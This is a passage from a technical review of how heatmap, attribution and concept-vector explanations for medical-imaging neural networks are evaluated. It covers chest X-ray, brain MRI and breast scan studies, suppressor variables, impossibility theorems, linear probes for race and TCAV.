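XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but marks whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method to beat the average map. Pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the chest, so a heatmap can get a decent overlap score just by marking those parts.

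Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and compared the two sets of heatmaps to measure what they called repeatability. For collapsed lungs, structural similarity ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, to 0.643 for XRAI. Two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung reached 0.976. Similarity usually fell further when the two networks had different designs. These figures are hard to interpret because two networks can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the explanations need not match, but they consider some stability desirable.

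Every method failed at least one of the study's tests. XRAI failed the scrambling test on both datasets because its heatmaps for a fully randomised network still resembled the originals more than heatmaps for two different patients resembled each other. Guided Backprop passed by this standard, although it had failed when Adebayo and colleagues judged it by how little its heatmaps changed. The study's main recommendation is that hospitals use a network trained to locate a disease if they want to know where it is. The study is less informative about faithfulness, because a heatmap that correctly showed the network relying on a chest drain would have lost points.

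In 2022, researchers at Stanford compared heatmaps with the performance of radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on 668 chest X-rays, and three others independently marked the same images as a human benchmark. The researchers tested seven heatmap methods on networks of up to three designs and produced a public dataset, CheXlocalize. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average intersection over union was 24.0% lower than the second group's, and its pointing game score was 29.4% lower.

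The results behind these averages varied widely by finding. Grad-CAM's intersection over union was 76.2% below the radiologists' for lung lesions, which are often small, but 128.1% above theirs for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The radiologists often disagreed about boundaries, and their highest intersection over union with the first group was only 0.720, for an enlarged heart. Grad-CAM did worst on small and irregular shapes, perhaps partly because software has to stretch its coarse grid over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide.

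A poor overlap score is hard to act on. In one result, the network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heatmap landed on the device only 35.5% of the time. As with the brain tumour heatmaps, the researchers could not tell whether the explanation or the network was at fault. If the explanation was at fault, a hospital might reject a sound system.

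In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested whether heatmaps respond to changes in the prediction, which doesn't require outlines. They altered chest X-rays so slightly that experts who tried to pick out the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time. In a commercial prototype, the alterations lowered the AUC by 8.6% without affecting the heatmaps. A radiologist using that prototype would have had no visual warning that its predictions had worsened.

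### Four ways to mask a breast scan

Medical researchers have been slow to check how the method of masking image patches affects heatmap scores. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested this on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The study used 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and kept 116 for testing. It removed patches in steps of 5% and compared four ways of masking them, using a black value, a white value, the darkest value in the scan, and attention masking.

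Attention masking works only on transformers. A transformer cuts an image into patches, and each layer shares information between patches through a mechanism called attention. Attention masking removes a patch by blocking the flow of information from it to the others. The network then uses only the remaining patches, so researchers don't have to invent pixel values to fill the gap.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
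|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

These scores are deletion areas, so lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients, and the other two methods combine gradients with the transformer's attention values. With black masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 for a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the gap was much wider, with Grad-CAM at 0.336 and random order at 0.512.

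Grad-CAM's score hardly changed between those two conditions, but the random order's score changed a great deal, so a study without the random order would have missed the effect. The black value was ten standard deviations below the mean, outside the range of the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues think such unnatural patches probably hid the differences between methods. If a few black patches ruin the prediction wherever they are, it no longer matters which patches are selected from the heatmap.

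The ranking also changed with the masking. Gradient Attention Rollout led with black masking, Grad-CAM led with white and with the darkest value, and they tied with attention masking. When the researchers counted only the first 30% of patches removed, Gradient Attention Rollout led again, 0.110 to 0.117. These gaps are all small compared with the uncertainty. With black masking, for example, the 95% interval for Grad-CAM ran from 0.338 to 0.356. The study is therefore stronger evidence that masking can determine whether a method appears to beat chance than that it determines which of two good methods ranks higher.

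Poolpol and colleagues found another unfair comparison. Grad-CAM explains the score for one chosen class, such as malignant, while simpler attention maps are the same for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for a plain map of the last layer's attention. So part of Grad-CAM's lead came from using heatmaps specific to the chosen class.

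The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans, although it was better at separating malignant cases from the rest, with an AUC of 0.81. Poolpol and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns what a network uses, whether or not the network is accurate. This is a fair defence of the measurement, but it does not show that the same methods would score best on a network accurate enough for a hospital to use. The researchers leave that question open.

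### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Some developers train networks to produce tidier heatmaps, then cite the higher overlap as evidence that the explanations have improved. Akter and colleagues tested that inference on the brain tumour scans described earlier. They compared an ordinary network with one that was also trained to keep its Grad-CAM heatmaps consistent, so that when software flipped or cropped a scan, the heatmap should flip or crop with it. The training never used the tumour outlines.

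| Score | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Relevance mass (higher is better) | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both overlap scores improved. Of the three perturbation scores, deletion worsened, insertion improved, and the score for removing whole regions stayed the same. The change in deletion is too small to prove that the heatmaps became less faithful, since the score varied by about 0.07 between the five ways of splitting the patients, and the researchers used only one random seed. The results do support Akter and colleagues' narrower conclusion that the gain in localisation did not come with a consistent gain in faithfulness, so studies should report the two separately.

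The results for single tumour types are stranger than the averages. With ordinary training, the heatmaps for pituitary tumours rarely pointed at the tumour, yet they had by far the best deletion score, at 0.07. Their insertion score was poor, at 0.43, so the deletion score alone doesn't show that the heatmaps found what the network used. Such a finding would be serious, because other researchers have shown that information outside the tumour can predict the tumour type in this dataset. Meningiomas, another tumour type, had the opposite pattern, with a poor deletion score of 0.69 and an excellent insertion score of 0.96.

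A simpler explanation that would fit both patterns is that the network tends to classify any badly damaged scan as a meningioma. Its confidence in "pituitary" would then fall sharply whichever pixels were removed first, while its confidence in "meningioma" would stay high after almost any removal. Scores for a random order of removal, like those in the breast MRI study, would help to distinguish this tendency from a real difference in faithfulness.

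### Eleven methods on eleven datasets

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (also 2026), used the most datasets of these comparisons. The researchers applied 11 methods to ordinary photographs and to ten MedMNIST sets, which include CT, ultrasound, skin and microscope images. The networks were ResNet-50, which is convolutional; ViT-Base, a transformer; and CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions. The six scores measured faithfulness, what they called localisation, and sensitivity to small changes in the image.

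No method was best on every network. SmoothGrad had the best overall rank on ResNet-50 but ranked near the bottom on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM led. Occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time and records the drop in confidence, led on CLIP. ViT-Base and CLIP have almost the same design, so how a network is trained seems to affect which heatmaps work. A smaller study, *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025), also found large differences between networks. On images of blood cells, the deletion area for one heatmap method ranged from 0.27 to 0.82 across four transformers.

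The detailed results in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* contain a striking disagreement between the two standard faithfulness scores. These are Grad-CAM's results on ResNet-50:

| Images | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.630, best of 11 | 0.165, worst of 11 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.474, worst of 11 | 0.411, best of 11 |

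On photographs, Grad-CAM's deletion score was worse than that of a method included as a lower bound, which follows random directions through the space of possible images and scored 0.082. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that insertion favours broad heatmaps, because they restore useful surroundings along with the object, while deletion favours sharp heatmaps that pick out the most important pixels. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are broad, so this explanation fits the results on photographs. It does not fit the results on ultrasound images, where six of the other methods had deletion areas above 0.9, meaning that the network stayed confident while most of the image was removed. Deletion scores are a poor measure of heatmap quality when the network gives a confident answer to a nearly blank scan.

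The benchmark has flaws that affect its rankings more than its individual scores. Its "localisation" scores are information curves, which track the network's performance as the highest-ranked parts of a blurred image are restored. They are another kind of perturbation score and don't use expert outlines, which MedMNIST lacks. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* uses the same kind of curve for brain tumours and COVID-19. The supplement gives identical values for the two versions of the curve, so the same result counts twice in the average. For two of the datasets, ResNet-50 put almost every image in one class, and all 11 methods scored exactly 0.500 on both curves. Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on photographs is 2.67 in the main paper but 4.50 in the supplement. The broad finding that the best method depends on the network agrees with the other studies, but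 the selection guide that Kowsar and colleagues derive from the ranks needs more support.

### Can stability stand in for clinical relevance?

Because so many scores conflict, researchers can also test the scores themselves against medical evidence. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) did this for seven scores and eight heatmap methods, using brain MRI from two large research collections. It compared each score with known differences in brain tissue, the volumes of brain regions, and radiologists' assessments. Many widely used scores had a negligible correlation with this evidence, and the network's design often affected them more than the heatmap's quality did. Only one score, which the paper calls robustness, did well throughout. It measures how similar the heatmaps remain when researchers retrain the network from a different random start.

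That is close to what Arun and colleagues called repeatability, and it takes little computation and needs no outlines. But the evidence for it is that it agrees with anatomy and with radiologists, so it measures whether heatmaps are plausible, not necessarily whether they are faithful. A method that always marked the same part of the brain, whatever the network had learned, would be perfectly stable. The chest X-ray results give some reason to worry about this, because XRAI was the most repeatable of the eight methods tested but failed the scrambling test on both datasets.

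## What would make an explanation correct?

Perturbation and overlap scores can rank heatmaps, but neither defines a correct heatmap. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap undermines the whole field. Inventors of interpretability methods usually start with an algorithm and show that its output looks useful on a few datasets, but they rarely state which question the output answers. LIME, a popular method, approximates a network's behaviour near one input with a simple linear model and reports that model's weights. Haufe and colleagues point out that LIME's inventors did not define which features it should highlight, so there is nothing to check its output against.

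Some researchers have proposed axioms, such as that a feature must get zero importance if the network's output does not mathematically depend on it. Haufe and colleagues accept such axioms as sanity checks, but a method can satisfy them and still lead its users to false conclusions.

### Suppressor variables

Their main evidence is the suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the target that still improves prediction because it helps cancel noise in another feature. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading might be high for a patient of 30 and normal for one of 70. A good model uses age to correct the reading and so diagnoses more accurately, even though age alone does not help predict who is ill.

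If an interpretability method marks age as important, a doctor could wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. A doctor who knows that it isn't could reject a sound model for relying on something irrelevant. Images can contain suppressors too. Lighting and weather do not determine whether a pedestrian is in the road, but a network may use the brightness of the background to adjust for the lighting on the pedestrian.

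Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature to which it gives non-zero importance is statistically associated with the target. They consider the property necessary for most uses of explanations, but not sufficient. For example, a method could give importance to a chest drain when the target is a collapsed lung and still have the property, because drains and collapsed lungs occur together.

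### An example with two features

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what popular methods do in a very small case. The target $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model receives two features:

$$x_1=y+\eta_1\qquad\qquad x_2=\eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ have variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and correlation $c$. The second feature is pure noise, but because it correlates with the noise in the first, it indicates how far off the first probably is. The best possible classifier computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and checks the sign, with these weights:

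$$w_1=\alpha\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, $c\,s_1/s_2$ is about 1.01, so the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The uninformative feature gets the slightly larger weight in absolute value. Using it makes the classifier more accurate, since the classifier is right about 97% of the time, compared with about 87% for the best classifier that uses only the first feature.

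The formulas that Wilming and colleagues derived give these scores for the same classifier (the rows use different scales):

| Method | What it measures | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes with the feature | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping | Rise in squared error when the feature is removed | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled between cases | 1.91 | 0.51 |
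| Activation pattern | Covariance between the feature and the model's output | above 0 | 0 |

Most of the other methods they examined also credit the suppressor:

- LIME
- Integrated Gradients
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision
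- partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature
- SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features.

Keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem, because with other noise settings the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. Using a simple model does not solve it either. This classifier has only two weights, so it is consistent with Rudin's advice to replace opaque networks with models that people can follow, yet its weights are still easy to misread.

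The last row contains a zero because the covariance between the second feature and the output is $c\,s_1s_2\,w_1+s_2^2\,w_2$, or 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711, which is zero. The classifier uses the second feature to make its output independent of that feature. Haufe and colleagues think such cases call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

Pixel flipping is a simple deletion test. Removing the suppressor makes the predictions worse, so a deletion test gives a high score to any method that marks it. Retraining the classifier after the removal doesn't fix this, because even the best new classifier falls from 97% to 87% without the suppressor. A faithfulness test can therefore miss an error in the method it evaluates.

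The methods that give the suppressor zero all use the model and the statistics of the training data. The activation pattern works for linear models, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) presents one of several attempts to extend it to networks. Haufe and colleagues report that these extensions have done better on benchmarks. They expect concept-based explanations to have similar problems with suppressors.

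### Benchmarks with known answers

Real scans do not come with labels showing which pixels carry information, so researchers build images in which they know which pixels do. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) used images of 8 by 8 pixels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the label appeared in the upper left and upper right. A classifier could use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left. Several methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, although of those two corners, only the lower left contained signal. LIME levelled off at an AUC of about 0.6 in separating informative pixels from the rest, while the activation pattern came close to 1.

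Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved to neural networks and larger images. The networks had to tell T-shaped from L-shaped Tetris blocks against three kinds of background. One background was smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels correlate, so pixels beside a shape help the network subtract the noise over it. Most of the 16 interpretability methods did worse on this background than on unsmoothed noise. In two of the four tasks, an edge detector that ignored the network beat nearly all of them.

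One of those two tasks exposes a weakness in the association property. Every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether the two match. Any single pixel in a shape is bright equally often in both classes, so it has no association with the label on its own, even though the two shapes together determine the label. Clark and colleagues count the shapes as the correct answer because they built the label from them, but the property as defined would rule out every pixel. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general point that interactions between variables can create information that no variable holds alone. This gap is serious because medical diagnosis often depends on such combinations.

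The closest of these benchmarks to medical practice uses real brain MRI. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) took scans of 1,007 healthy adults and drew three to five artificial lesions on each slice. The lesions on a slice were either all round or all irregular, and the networks had to classify the slice by lesion shape. For a slice with $n$ lesion pixels, the score was the share of the heatmap's $n$ brightest pixels that fell on a lesion.

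Most of the networks were over 90% accurate, but heatmaps for individual slices ranged from very good to very poor. Among equally accurate networks, those first trained on brain scans produced better heatmaps than those first trained on ordinary photographs. Some of the poor scores may be unfair to the methods. All the lesions in a slice have the same type, so a network could classify the slice from one lesion and ignore the rest. A faithful heatmap would then lose points for marking only that lesion.

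Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps reflect what a network has learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using images in which a watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group of networks learned the shortcut, and their AUC dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal. The researchers then added the watermark to test images and measured how much importance five methods assigned to the watermarked area. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

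A developer who saw a bright watermark in such a heatmap could not conclude that the network had learned a shortcut. The evidence that the heatmaps misdescribe the networks is weaker, because watermarks also affected the output of networks trained without them. The AUC of these networks was slightly lower when half of the test images had watermarks, at 0.87 instead of 0.90.

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform meant to score new methods automatically on the 8 by 8 images, the Tetris shapes and the artificial lesions. This would stop inventors from choosing their own tests, but it wouldn't show how a method performs on real patients. Nobody knows how common strong suppressors are in real scans, and Wilming and colleagues expect the answer to vary between applications. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between round and irregular lesions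 has no direct physiological basis. In one of the Tetris tasks, the shapes stood out far more than most objects of interest do. The benchmarks are best at providing counterexamples. If a method marks the wrong pixels in a simple, controlled case, anyone who expects it to do better on a harder one needs a good argument.

Oliveira and colleagues chose not to use experts' outlines as the correct answer. Experts can overlook a pattern that a network has detected, and they can be wrong about which signs matter. Medical opinion also changes, and Oliveira and colleagues give the disputed role of protein plaques in dementia as an example.

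### Should an explanation describe the model or the data?

Much of this work comes from one group around Stefan Haufe in Berlin, and other researchers reject its starting assumption. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that an explanation must reflect the model, not the process that produced the data. A benchmark's designer knows which pixels carry information but can't guarantee that the network learned to use them. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) makes a similar point about chest X-rays. Comparing explanations with regions marked by people mainly evaluates the network and the explanation together.

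On this view, a correct explanation includes any suppressor that the model uses. The classifier in the two-feature example multiplies the second feature by −0.71, and the gradient for that feature is also −0.71. The gradient therefore describes the model exactly, but it counts as a false positive under the association property. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) also takes the model's behaviour as its standard, even when the model relies on spurious correlations. It uses synthetic data so that researchers can change one feature at a time without producing unnatural inputs.

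The same dispute divides users of Shapley values, the averaging scheme behind SHAP. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an interventional version, which measures how the prediction changes when a feature is forced to a new value and the others are left alone. It also describes a conditional version, which measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value, which also gives information about correlated features. Some critics object that the conditional version confuses association with causation, others that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of values that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. Both versions give the second feature in the two-feature example non-zero importance, so choosing between them doesn't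 solve the problem of suppressors.

Haufe's group partly accepts the reply. Wilming and colleagues grant that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, but add that nobody can interpret that influence without knowing the data. If the two features had been independent and both informative, similar weights would have meant that the model was adding up evidence rather than cancelling noise.

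Marking suppressors is also useful for safety. A model that corrects blood pressure for age has learned the correction from one population, and it may be wrong in another, so a hospital would want to know that the model makes it. The reply therefore seems right that marking a suppressor is not an error about the model, but Haufe and colleagues also seem right that a doctor would probably misunderstand the mark.

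### What attribution scores cannot reveal about a model

Describing the model is also harder than it sounds. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved limits that apply even if the data do not matter at all. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the scores $\phi_j$ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of baseline inputs, such as a black image:

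$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)]$$

It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

The user wants to know how the model responds when one feature changes within some range around its current value. The main theorem requires that some of the baseline lie outside that range, and that the family of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple bends outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

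A hypothetical example with one feature shows why this is a problem. If the feature's baseline is 0 and its current value is 1, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, falls and then rises | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
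| C, rises and then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Models A and B have the same score, but only B responds to the feature near its present value. Model C has a high score but does not respond there. The score does not measure this local response because it depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the present value.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. Suppose the user has a rule for deciding from the score whether the model responds to a feature. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it reports no response when there is none. If the rule has to work for every model in the family, their sum can be at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The scores alone therefore cannot guarantee that a model ignores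 a watermark on an X-ray or that raising a feature would raise the output.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the methods on both kinds of question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests used single pixels, whereas radiologists look at whole regions, so the results may understate how well heatmaps work in practice.

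The results leave several options open. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and all the methods work for linear models. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM because Grad-CAM is not complete, but this is not evidence that Grad-CAM works. A user can also skip the explanation, change the input many times and record the output each time. For ten pixels of a watermark and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

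### Matching the explanation to its purpose

Bilodeau and colleagues and Haufe and colleagues begin from different ideas of correctness, but both want researchers to define the task before choosing a method. Different tasks need different information:

| Purpose | What the explanation has to get right | Should it mark a suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing inputs that a model does not need | Influence on the output | Yes |
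| Predicting the effect of a changed input, such as a faulty camera | Influence on the output under that particular change | Yes |
| Finding new signs of a disease | Association with the disease, alone or in combination | No |
| Finding shortcuts | Influence, association, and the reason for the association | Only if it identifies it as a suppressor |
| Choosing a treatment | The feature's effect on the disease itself | No |

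Neither notion of correctness is enough to choose a treatment. A symptom can influence the model and be associated with the disease, but treating the symptom may leave the disease unchanged.

Shortcuts matter most for safety, and finding them takes both kinds of information. A chest drain and a suppressor can look equally bright in a heatmap but need opposite responses. Training a network to ignore the drain may help it with patients who have not yet been treated, whereas training the two-feature classifier to ignore its suppressor would lower its accuracy from 97% to 87%. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both influence the model and are associated with the target. That would remove pure suppressors, but also features that are informative only in combination, and it would keep the drain.

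## How can one measure whether a network has learned a named concept?

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a network's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the highlighted area covers a mole, the network may have relied on the mole's colour, its size or its ragged border. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review written at the car supplier Continental, Schwalbe (2022) argues that safety assessment needs access to a network's internal representations, which heatmaps do not give. The methods in the review test whether a layer's activations encode a concept that people can name, how well they encode it, and in what form.

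### Probes and the controls they need

The simplest such test is a probe, which works as follows:

1. Freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run labelled images through it and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of those activations.
4. Test the classifier on new images.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could work out the property for itself from activations that barely represent it.

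The best-known medical example is *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. The main networks identified Black patients with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on three datasets. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and from disease labels at most 0.61. Heatmaps did not help find the source of the networks' accuracy. When the researchers covered the areas that Grad-CAM highlighted, the AUC stayed above 0.86, and a single ninth of the image was often almost as informative as the whole.

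The researchers had trained those networks to identify race. To test whether a diagnostic network would learn race without that training, they froze a network trained to detect disease and probed its second-to-last layer for race. The probe reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. Banerjee and colleagues concluded that such networks are likely to pick up racial cues and use them in their decisions.

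Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, ran the same kind of probe on several networks, including two that had never seen an X-ray. These are the AUCs for race on CheXpert, a public set of X-rays from Stanford:

| What the network had learned before probing | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| To diagnose X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
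| To diagnose X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| To classify ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe for race did just as well on a network trained on photographs as on the one trained to diagnose disease, so its AUC of 0.78 is no evidence that learning to diagnose disease had taught the network anything about race. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a probe can do much better than that even on a network with random weights, because enough of the image still passes through.

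Two more controls guard against memorised answers. CheXpert has about three X-rays per patient, so a probe could do well by recognising patients from its training set. Glocker and colleagues therefore kept all of a patient's X-rays in the same subset, so that the probe was tested only on patients it had not seen. The second control is to retrain the probe with the labels shuffled between patients. If a layer has more activations than there are training images, a linear probe can almost always fit even shuffled labels perfectly, so its training accuracy is uninformative. On held-out patients, the shuffled probe's AUC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays clearly higher, information has probably leaked between the training and test sets.

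### From a probe to a concept vector

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the output depends on it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to measure that dependence. An analyst collects a set of images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer.

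The classifier's score for activations $a$ is $w\cdot a+b$. Moving the activations a distance $\varepsilon$ along a unit vector $u$ changes the score by $\varepsilon\,w\cdot u$, which is largest when $u$ points the same way as $w$. The concept vector is therefore $v=w/\lVert w\rVert$, the direction that most increases the classifier's score for the concept.

The next step is to measure how the network's own output responds to a move in that direction. If $g_k$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, which turns activations into a score for class $k$, the sensitivity for an image $x$ is:

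$$S_k(x)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{g_k(a(x)+\varepsilon v)-g_k(a(x))}{\varepsilon}=\nabla g_k(a(x))\cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S_k(x)$ is positive.

In an invented example, a layer has two activations, and the concept vector for "ragged border" is (0.6, 0.8). For one melanoma image, the gradient of the melanoma score is (0.4, −0.1). The sensitivity is 0.24 − 0.08 = 0.16, which is positive, so the image counts toward the TCAV score. For a second image, the gradient is (0.1, −0.3) and the sensitivity is 0.06 − 0.24 = −0.18, so that image does not count. If 72 of 100 melanoma images have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.72.

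That number means little on its own, because any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure with random images in place of the concept images. A score of 0.72 stands out if these random "concepts" score between 0.42 and 0.58, but not if they score anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Such a wide spread is realistic, because when only one linear layer follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image. Every vector then scores either 0 or 1, even if it is meaningless.

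Kim and colleagues recompute the concept vector many times, typically 500, with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In their experiments, this removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras. Even with this test, the score counts only signs, so an image whose output barely rises counts as much as one whose output jumps.

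### Captions and retinas

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could partly verify. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Testing the networks on photographs without captions showed roughly how much each relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched that reliance. They also asked 50 people to judge from heatmaps whether the picture or the caption mattered more to two of the networks. People were right only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

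The first medical use of TCAV was on a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use and a low score to an irrelevant one. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, which might explain why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the researchers consulted wanted to make the network rely less on that sign. This change would have tested whether the sign caused the errors, but the researchers did not make it.

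*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) applies the idea to much larger models that take both images and text. To compute the concept vectors, it uses a second model to score how strongly each image shows each concept, so nobody has to collect examples by hand. This makes it practical to test many concepts, but any systematic mistake in the scores becomes part of the vectors.

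### Concepts that come in degrees

Many medical concepts are matters of degree. Every cell nucleus has a size, so sorting tissue images into those with and without "nucleus size" makes little sense. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2019) replaces the classifier with a linear regression. If $c_j$ is the average nucleus area in image $j$, the regression finds the vector $v$ that makes $v\cdot a(x_j)$ fit $c_j$ best across all the images. The vector $v$ then points towards the representation of larger nuclei.

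They also proposed a score that takes the size of the sensitivities into account:

$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the concept's variation that the regression explains, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivities. For example, an $R^2$ of 0.6, a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04 give a score of 0.3. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the score would be 0.06, because the concept would raise the output in some images and lower it in others. The researchers then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, so the strongest concept gets 1 or −1.

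The network in the study classified patches of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients as tumour or not, with 92.4% accuracy. The concept measurements came from 300 patches of breast tissue in a different dataset, in which people had outlined the nuclei. The researchers then measured sensitivities on 300 lymph node patches.

| Measure of the nuclei | TCAV score | Br | Effect on the tumour score |
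|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast (how sharply brightness varies) | 0.75 | 0.25 | Raises it |
| Correlation (how predictable a pixel is from its neighbours) | 0.1 | −1 | Lowers it |
| Euler number (whether the shapes have holes) | – | about 0 | None found |

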